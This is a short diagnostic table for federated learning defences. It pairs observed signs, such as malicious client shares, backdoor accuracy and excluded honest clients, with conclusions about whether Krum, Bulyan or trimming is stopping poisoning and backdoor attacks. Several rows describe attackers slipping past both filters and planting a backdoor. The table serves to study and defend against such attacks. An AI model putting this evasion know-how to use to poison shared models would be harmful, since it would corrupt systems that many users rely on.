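| The same clients excluded in almost every round, and low accuracy on their kind of data | Bulyan is filtering out honest clients with unusual data |
| Malicious share of 24% received, 44% selected and near 0% averaged | Krum favours the attackers, and only trimming is stopping them |
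| Malicious share of 24% received, 44% selected and 100% averaged | The attackers have passed both filters |
| Clean accuracy steady, backdoor accuracy rising after the attack starts | The attackers have planted a backdoor |
| Backdoor accuracy already high before the attack | The trigger fools even an unpoisoned model |
| Simple attacks excluded, but the informed attacker selected | The filter stops only careless attackers |
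| Higher backdoor accuracy with Bulyan than with a plain average, in repeated runs | Bulyan is discarding honest values that would have diluted the attack |
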